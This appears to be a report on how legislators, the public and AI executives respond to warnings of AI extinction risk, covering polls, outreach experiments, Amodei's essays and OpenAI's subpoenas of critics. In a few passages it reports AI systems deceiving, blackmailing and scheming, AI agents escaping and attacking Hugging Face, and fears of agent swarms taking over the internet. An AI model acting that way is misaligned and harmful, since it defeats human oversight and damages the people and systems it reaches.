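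Each office received one of six emails, which varied in content and theme. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, background on the think tank and a link to its website. The theme was either economic and technological competition or ethics and social effects. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and the other about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error.

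The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked a link to further material, clicked to register for a webinar for state legislators that December, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Both figures are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean 134 of every 1,000 offices that were sent stories. The ethical theme did as well as the economic one among offices of both parties. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, and so did those in better-resourced legislatures.

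The result is good evidence that many legislators' offices want help with a subject they don't know, and that a story can interest them as much as a fact sheet. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to warnings about extinction. The researchers sent their emails a year before ChatGPT, and neither a trade rival nor a wrongful arrest sounds like science fiction, so the study could not show whether legislators are reluctant to be seen taking a strange idea seriously. Clicking is also private and takes almost no effort. An aide may have done it, and someone who opens a fact sheet may still vote against the bill.

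Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, ran an experiment on briefings while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, none of them about AI. He explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and drew four at random for each legislator. This let him compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of legislators who hadn't. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) concludes that such briefings help legislators take positions.

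ControlAI contacted as many parliamentarians as it could, so it cannot compare those it invited with a similar group it didn't. It could have invited a random half of the Commons and compared everyone in that half, including those who refused, with the other half. Even that comparison would have been imperfect, because supporters recruit their colleagues and would soon have reached members who weren't invited.

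### Ridicule or ignorance

The evidence for lawmakers' ignorance is stronger, partly because some of it comes from people who aren't advocates. MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action* reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat studying for a master's degree in computer science, guessed in March 2026 that perhaps 25 of about 430 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy. He blamed members' lack of technical background. An American advocate quoted by García Martínez met a representative in 2025 who didn't know that large language models are hard to interpret, and a district office director who needed help explaining what a data centre is.

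Open ridicule is rare in these accounts, but the advocates were badly placed to see it. A lawmaker who thinks extinction is absurd can ignore the email, and García Martínez doesn't count how many did. She and Wasil both point out that people who accept a meeting are usually too polite to call it a waste of time, so both looked for favours that required some commitment, such as an introduction to a colleague or a public signature. The senior Democrat who said in September 2026 that "extreme predictions" damaged the speaker's credibility was speaking anonymously to a reporter.

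AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 that was separate from the advocates' meetings. Members worried about fake pornography, AI's energy use and chatbots handling government data. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, then asked the panel whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". AP describes no mockery of the question. However, the members had chosen to attend, and Anthropic had recently said that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely.

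Fear of ridicule may matter more than ridicule itself. Wasil expected lawmakers to laugh, but they didn't, and the MPs who predicted that nobody would sign were guessing about their colleagues. The pattern of signatures fits this explanation. About a third of the lawmakers briefed in the first period signed, and nearly half did over the whole campaign, which implies a rate of around 60% in the later meetings. If briefings worked only by informing lawmakers, the rate should have stayed about the same. The 48.5% rate over 160 meetings also accounts for only about 78 signatures, so some 45 of the 125 signatories probably signed without a briefing or before it began. Lawmakers seem to have found it easier to sign once others had. But ControlAI's pitch also improved, AI was in the news more, and supporters may have introduced the colleagues most likely to agree, so the cause is unclear from these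 figures.

Even lawmakers who were informed and not embarrassed by the subject often did nothing. Wasil met aides who believed the danger was real but left it to others to address. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up practical steps earlier in her meetings. Wasil wished he had arrived with a draft bill.

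## What surveys and experiments show about the public

Lawmakers who feared ridicule were partly guessing at what voters would think of them, and polls suggest most voters would not have ridiculed them. Since 2023, most Americans have usually told pollsters that AI could threaten humanity. Far fewer say extinction is likely, and very few rank AI among the issues they care about most.

### Polls from 2015 to 2026

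In April 2015, Monmouth University asked US adults how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The public was already divided when hardly anyone had used a chatbot, with 44% very or somewhat worried. Monmouth repeated the question in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and the figure was 55%.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 61% said AI posed risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. One reader commented "keep it out of NORAD!", a joke about *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. In December 2025, YouGov found 77% concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, Axios reports. Two more polls followed the alarm of September 2026, one for Politico and one by Quinnipiac University,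 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Pollster | Respondents | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth | US adults | Worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence? | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | US adults | Same | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | US adults | Does AI pose risks to humanity? | 61% agreed |
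| December 2025 | YouGov | US adults | Concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity? | 77% concerned |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac | US adults | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

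Only the two Monmouth polls can be compared over time, because the other pollsters asked different questions. The drop from 77% to 63% doesn't mean that Americans became less worried in 2026, a year when AI systems attacked real companies.

None of these pollsters asked whether the danger was science fiction. The nearest measure is the share of people who rejected it: 22% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 22% who told Politico's pollster that the risk was very small or nonexistent, and 25% who told Quinnipiac they were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Even some of those people may have thought the danger was real but distant. Outright dismissal therefore seems to have been a minority view since at least 2023. The 2015 result is harder to interpret, because more than half of Americans weren't worried and nobody asked them why.

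People use films to explain a worry as well as to mock one. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI. "People relate to that," he said. But his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

### The Politico poll of September 2026

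Public First, a research firm in London, began interviewing for Politico five days after Coxon's resignation, and was still interviewing when President Trump called the danger a hoax. Politico's own summary, which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes, was that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown by 2024 presidential vote:

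| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 26% | 17% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 29% | 27% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Don't know whether to pause | 22% | 13% | 16% |

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters see at least a moderate risk. The rows in the table add up to 72% and 61%, a difference that rounding can just about explain. Either way, the gap is about ten points, nearly all of it from the "significant" answer. The most alarmed respondents were equally common in both groups.

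Harris and Trump voters were further apart on what to do, with a clear majority of Harris voters wanting a pause and Trump voters close to evenly split. An Associated Press-NORC poll in October found a similar gap, with about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast. Many Republicans seem to accept that there is a danger without wanting to slow down, a position that Trump's argument about China would encourage. People who had voted for neither candidate must have been less decided than either group, because 22% of all adults had no view on a pause.

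The poll question about a pause gave a reason with each option. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the poll, one option was that AI is already good enough and developers should suspend work to reduce the risks. The other was that they should carry on because advanced AI could bring important benefits. Someone who wanted slower progress had to pick one of these or say "don't know".

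Cumhuriyet also reports that about half of respondents thought AI executives believed their own warnings. Another 26% called the warnings marketing, meant to make the products look more powerful or important. Critics had made the same charge against the extinction statement in 2023.

### How wording changes the result

In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 US adults, partly to re-test the results of a recent YouGov poll. Nearly half of YouGov's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities instead asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a set time. *Effective AI Outreach*, which compares the two polls, reports that only 9% thought this at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 72% also said they worried about AI little or not at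 all.

These answers are consistent, because a person can call a 2% chance of extinction unlikely and still be very concerned about it, as they should be. But campaigners can get a high number by asking about concern, while sceptics can get a low one by asking whether extinction is likely by a given date.

The word "could" also makes a large difference. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. A few months later, the Democratic data analyst David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". September's events fell between the two polls and may explain part of the difference. Much of it probably comes from the wording, since Shor's respondents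 could think a threat likely without thinking extinction likely.

Half of the Americans surveyed by the Future of Life Institute (2025) thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Because the question was conditional, an optimist who expects good safeguards can agree, and significant harm may fall far short of extinction. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it had an interest in a high figure, but the question is worded plainly enough for readers to take that into account.

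Support for a pause depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of AI development, 30% of respondents chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The 48% who supported a pause in Politico's poll therefore probably include many who would have preferred a slowdown if offered one. Lesser measures have broader support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

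Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The advocates mainly warn about autonomous AI. A headline that three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival is accurate, but many of them may be thinking of a terrorist or a foreign government using AI.

### Concern and priority

Salience, how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, affects what politicians do at least as much as agreement does. In the Argument poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Although 27% of voters thought extinction likely, a quarter of all voters thought so and still didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI therefore had other reasons, such as jobs, although rounding makes this a rough estimate.

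It seems strange to expect the end of humanity and care more about something else. People may agree with a pollster's alarming statement without having thought much about it, or they may believe it but see nothing that they or a politician could do. Theusch told the reporter that there was nothing he could do to control AI. Voters who name inflation as a top issue may also take the question to be about what the government should fix this year.

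Salience then rose quickly. According to Zvi, Shor reported in the autumn of 2026 that it had grown as much in the past week as in the whole previous year. Asked where AI now ranked among voters' issues, Shor said 22nd out of 39, near the middle of the list and about level with crime. Voters still ranked 21 issues higher, even though 64% in the same polling saw a likely threat to human survival.

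Chapman University's annual survey of American fears ranks AI much higher. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, before the Hugging Face attack. Respondents rate how much they fear each thing separately, so they don't have to choose between worries. The top AI fears are also about politics and the economy rather than extinction.

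The same difference appears within the AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. Respondents could call everything important, and they mostly did. Advocates accept that this is a weakness. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

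One result from Quinnipiac's late-September poll suggests that the month's events changed people's attention more than their expectations. In the poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though the escapes, the resignation and the president's posts had all happened in between. But the question was about daily life, and someone might have become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answer.

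### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

The distraction argument, applied to public opinion, is that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. Polls can't show whether this is true. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it in three online experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance.

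Hoes and Gilardi divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

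The extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These are modest effects, about 7% and 6% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. The results for immediate harms were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction stories | P-value, adjusted for the number of tests |
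|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the stories had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the first result in the table meets that threshold, and it goes against the distraction argument, because people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of immediate harm. The only possible sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, but it narrowly missed the threshold and didn't recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000.

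In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the two as about equal in impact, which is odd if they took extinction literally. Perhaps people find it hard to rate human extinction and misinformation on the same ten-point scale.

Hoes had no evident sympathy for people who warn that AI could cause extinction. When the paper came out, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom", a phrase that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes disapprovingly, though it accepts the finding. The study's participants were paid volunteers from an online panel who answered straight after reading five headlines, so it can't show what years of coverage do. It also measured individual opinion, and a September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, points out that the result leaves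 open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Which harms make people act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial to learn what turns concern into action. The 3,467 British adults who took part read randomly assigned arguments about harms from AI, drawn from a set of 11 that included environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The group reports in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* that environmental damage did most to make people willing to act, and extinction did least.

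*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) gives scores from the trial's index of willingness to act: 100 for the environment, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The scores rank the arguments but are not percentages of people who acted, so the gap in actual behaviour could be large or small. More than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which makes the trial more informative than one that only asked about intentions.

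If the researchers divided participants equally, about 315 people read each argument. With a quarter of them signing, chance could move one group's rate by about five percentage points either way. The trial can therefore distinguish the arguments with the highest signing rates from those with the lowest more reliably than it can rank those in the middle. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, but the researchers randomly assigned only the arguments, so the association may reflect that people already inclined to sign petitions get angry more easily.

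Social Change Lab also has ties to the climate movement. In its Manifund proposal for the project, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders and says its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. Preregistration limits how far these ties could have influenced the analysis, but the results still depend on which 11 arguments were chosen and how they were worded. The organization also warns in the proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail outside it.

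In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest three reasons why extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about their own death, they find exponential change hard to imagine, and a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue. All three are plausible, but we can't tell which is right from a ranking of messages.

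Present, local harms may not be the only ones that move people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment that compared stories about AI's risks. The most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical story set in the future, while the others came from news reports. Having a particular person to care about may matter more than whether the harm has happened yet.

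The other study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk if AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The study had no control group, and an audience that starts at 50% is very different from the general public. Still, the result suggests that about an hour of argument can change people's views a lot, whereas five headlines changed those of Hoes and Gilardi's participants only slightly. Neither study measured whether the change lasted.

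Who gives the warning also matters. Engagious (2026), a message-testing firm, told respondents they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Respondents supported all six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates who want a particular law may therefore not need to convince people first that AI could cause extinction.

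Surveys and experiments both show that people worry more about immediate harms than about extinction, and that concern doesn't readily become action. The results on jobs conflict. Job loss is the harm people mention most without prompting, and jobs and children did best in Trippenbach's test, but jobs came well behind the environment in the British trial. Differences in country, wording and the action measured could all explain this.

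Surveys also differ on how opinion is changing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The American polls show no comparable fall, so a change in the question or the sample seems more likely than a collapse in concern. The same essay compares about 300 people at an anti-extinction protest in London with more than 1,800 signatures against one data centre in Pennsylvania. That comparison is unfair to the protesters, because marching takes much more time than signing.

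The British trial came before September 2026, when warnings about extinction dominated the news and public attention to AI jumped. People who ignored the subject on a questionnaire in March might respond differently after AI company employees had confirmed it. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial since.

### Films and beliefs about AI

Evidence that science fiction shapes these beliefs is thin. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews with specialists, most of whom thought the dominant stories about AI came from science-fiction authors and distracted people from what the technology could do. These are informed opinions, which the researchers didn't test on the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review, suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative minds feel vivid, but notes that the causal role of such descriptions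 still needs testing.

The nerve-agent story comes closest to a test of fiction, since it was invented. But it also differed from the news stories in its victim, weapon and setting, so the experiment can't show that being fictional helped. A better test of whether films create the fear would randomly assign people to watch either a film about hostile machines or another thriller, then ask them about extinction some weeks later. A second experiment could test whether films make a sober warning easier to dismiss, by showing everyone the same warning, with a picture of a Terminator for half the participants and a data centre for the rest. Both effects could be real, and in a poll they would partly cancel out.

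## What lab executives say about safety advocates

Americans are divided over whether AI executives believe their own warnings, and the executives disagree about the danger. Some deny it, while others accept it but distance themselves from the advocates who first raised it. In 2025, OpenAI demanded private records from nonprofits that had criticised it. A year later, the heads of the leading labs were the most prominent people calling for slower AI development, and some advocates doubted that this was good news.

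### Executives who reject the danger

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when the extinction statement appeared in 2023, was probably the best-known sceptic at any large AI company. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he understands LeCun to be arguing that there is no need to worry about AI going rogue and murdering people because, like a robot vacuum cleaner, it has nowhere to get such an impulse. Amodei replies that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming that no developer wanted. This is a good answer to the claim that such behaviour has no source, but it doesn't answer LeCun's other argument, that AI will improve gradually and people will develop countermeasures.

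LeCun also accused the leaders of AI companies of spreading fear to capture their regulators. Critics of the industry made the same charge. Meta had its own reasons to dislike the fear, because it let outside developers download its models and a licensing law might have stopped that. LeCun's boss, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2016 that worry about an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg had asked Elon Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

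Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies the labs with chips. In 2023 he told a writer for *The New Yorker* that he had never worried about AI: "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." He compared it to a microwave oven. But knowing how a chip processes data does not reveal what goals a trained system has learned, and researchers can't yet read those goals. The National reports his remark that worried people have a "God complex", which is about their character, much like the word "doomer". *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that during Trump's phone call in September 2026, Huang agreed that there had been too much alarmism and said companies could choose their own pace.

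### Amodei on "doomerism"

Amodei writes in the January essay that AI that is intelligent, persistent and hard to control is "a recipe for existential danger". But his first rule for discussing the risks is to "avoid doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI's risks "in a quasi-religious way".

In 2023 and 2024, he writes, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He says they used off-putting language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025–2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

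He names none of these people, so readers can't check whether they were as bad as he says. The poor messaging he blames may have made the later backlash worse, but it can't explain dismissals that came before it. The Obama administration had put the subject off in 2016, and reporters laughed at it in March 2023, when the wave of warnings had barely begun.

Few of the organised advocates fit the narrow definition of a doomer. MIRI's leaders expect extinction unless governments respond aggressively, so they think people can still prevent it. Amodei mainly disagrees with them about how much their argument proves. They reason that almost any goal gives a capable system a motive to seek power. He calls this a "vague conceptual argument" that people mistake for proof, and objects that it assumes a system that single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models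 instead pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text. He prefers a looser argument that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be both persistent and destructive, and that the harm could grow as models become more capable.

Amodei objects to science-fiction language, but he borrows a lot from fiction himself. He opens the essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, and he titles the section on loss of control "I'm sorry, Dave", HAL's line from *2001*. Another of his essays, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He also suggests that AI models learn from many stories in which machines rebel, and that this could inadvertently lead them to rebel too.

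In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei presents himself as the reasonable man between two extremes while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". An executive who wants officials to accept modest rules does benefit from the contrast with people who want drastic ones. In January Amodei wanted transparency laws and limits on chip exports, and said much stronger action might become necessary if stronger evidence appeared. That position is defensible, and he could have argued for it without using the word "doomerism".

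Altman distanced himself from the warning about extinction more than from the people giving it. In 2015, while co-founding OpenAI, he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. In a September 2024 essay, the only specific downside he named was upheaval in the labour market. He may have changed his mind as he watched the technology develop. By then he was also running a company with large investors and a growing stake in what regulators thought.

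### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, was suing it for abandoning its original mission, and Encode filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena for documents to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Encode, which had three full-time employees, received one too. At the time, legislators were still debating SB 53, the California safety bill, which Encode also supported.

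Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary, reproduces the nine requests to Encode. Five were about its dealings with Musk, in some cases along with Zuckerberg, Meta and the Future of Life Institute. Another was about bids to buy OpenAI, including Musk's of February 2025. The remaining three were not limited to Musk or anyone else. OpenAI asked for:

- the identity of every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates
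- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

OpenAI said it wanted to find out who was paying its critics. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary accused them of evading the question, according to The Decoder. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that it was suspicious for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation. When people pointed out that OpenAI had requested "all" documents about SB 53, he said this was standard wording that lawyers on each side then narrow.

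Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he waited to go public until the governor had signed SB 53 because he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to overshadow the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He also said he laughed out loud at a post in which Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. In that passage, Lehane discussed the law, including his preference for a single federal standard, and didn't attack the advocates.

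Encode was one of several nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, and at least seven have disclosed receiving subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in practice asked him to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about its plans to restructure. If OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he wrote, he would have replied "man I wish". He suggested that the subpoena may have made his group uninsurable, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

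OpenAI had a reason to check whether Musk was funding its critics, since he was suing the company and had tried to buy it. Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, accepts that the company was entitled to make narrow, well-founded requests about Musk. But Page says it is highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing a brief of this kind, and that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. He adds that three of the other groups, including Johnston's, had filed no brief in the case. All of them had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Page is not neutral, since he had worked with several of these groups on one of those campaigns, but his claim about who filed briefs can be checked.

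The wording of the requests also counts against Kwon's explanation. OpenAI asked for everything about SB 53 and mentioned Musk only as one example of what that included. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That could plausibly explain why the requests were so broad, but Kwon later defended them when he could have blamed the lawyers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone, but a tiny organisation that receives such a request has to pay for legal advice whatever the motive.

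Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI shouldn't become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

Encode handed over no documents. Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection, and wrote that a magistrate judge had criticised the company's wider conduct in gathering evidence for the case. Kwon said that "discovery is now closed", meaning that the time for demanding documents was over, and complained that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered. Neither of Kwon's replies contained evidence that Musk had funded Encode. OpenAI later won the trial against Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

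### The call for a slowdown

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he published an essay calling for such a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

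He still thinks the pause that advocates proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because researchers would not have known what to do with it. Models were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would, in his view, have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two to study them would be useful.

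This argument has merit, but it depends on time being useful only for experiments on models. The signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted time to write shared safety rules and set up audits, and governments could have started on both while models were still weak. Three years later, Amodei asked for some of the same things.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
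2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because coordination between competitors can be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

For the third step, he ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Banning a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little of the American lead.

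Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI lab and Musk's xAI agreed with Dario Amodei within 24 hours, though they supported somewhat different things. Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and that it needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his own proposal that competitors examine each other's models before release. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked Amodei's essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

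The executives quickly became the main public voices for caution, partly because they could make changes that advocates could only request. Altman could open OpenAI to evaluators with a post on social media, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month halt to model training collected more than 30,000 signatures but did not stop any training runs. But the executives were also asking for less. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", while some advocates now want an indefinite halt.

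In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He defends the company's founding strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a successful lab adopts a responsible practice and its competitors copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He acknowledges that the strategy works best for a lab in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

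The essay also outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and provide for slower progress at the frontier generally. Advocates had been asking for the first few of these measures for years. As a voluntary first step, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

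### Whether the warnings are marketing

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares the labs with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works at AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, thinks AI executives use a new tactic: they exaggerate future dangers so that regulators neglect present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but none of them observed it.

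Musk is Kayser-Bril's best example, since he started his own AI company that same year. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind never signed the March letter, so they broke no promise. Kayser-Bril also says that US government documents, such as those from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. But the Obama administration's report that year did discuss human extinction, though it recommended doing little about it. He doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a plan, and thinks they probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

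Another version, about investors, became popular in September 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the labs were building "a wall or a moat". If investors and suppliers come to see the largest labs as the safest choice, smaller competitors will find it harder to grow. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, including military systems that already kill people.

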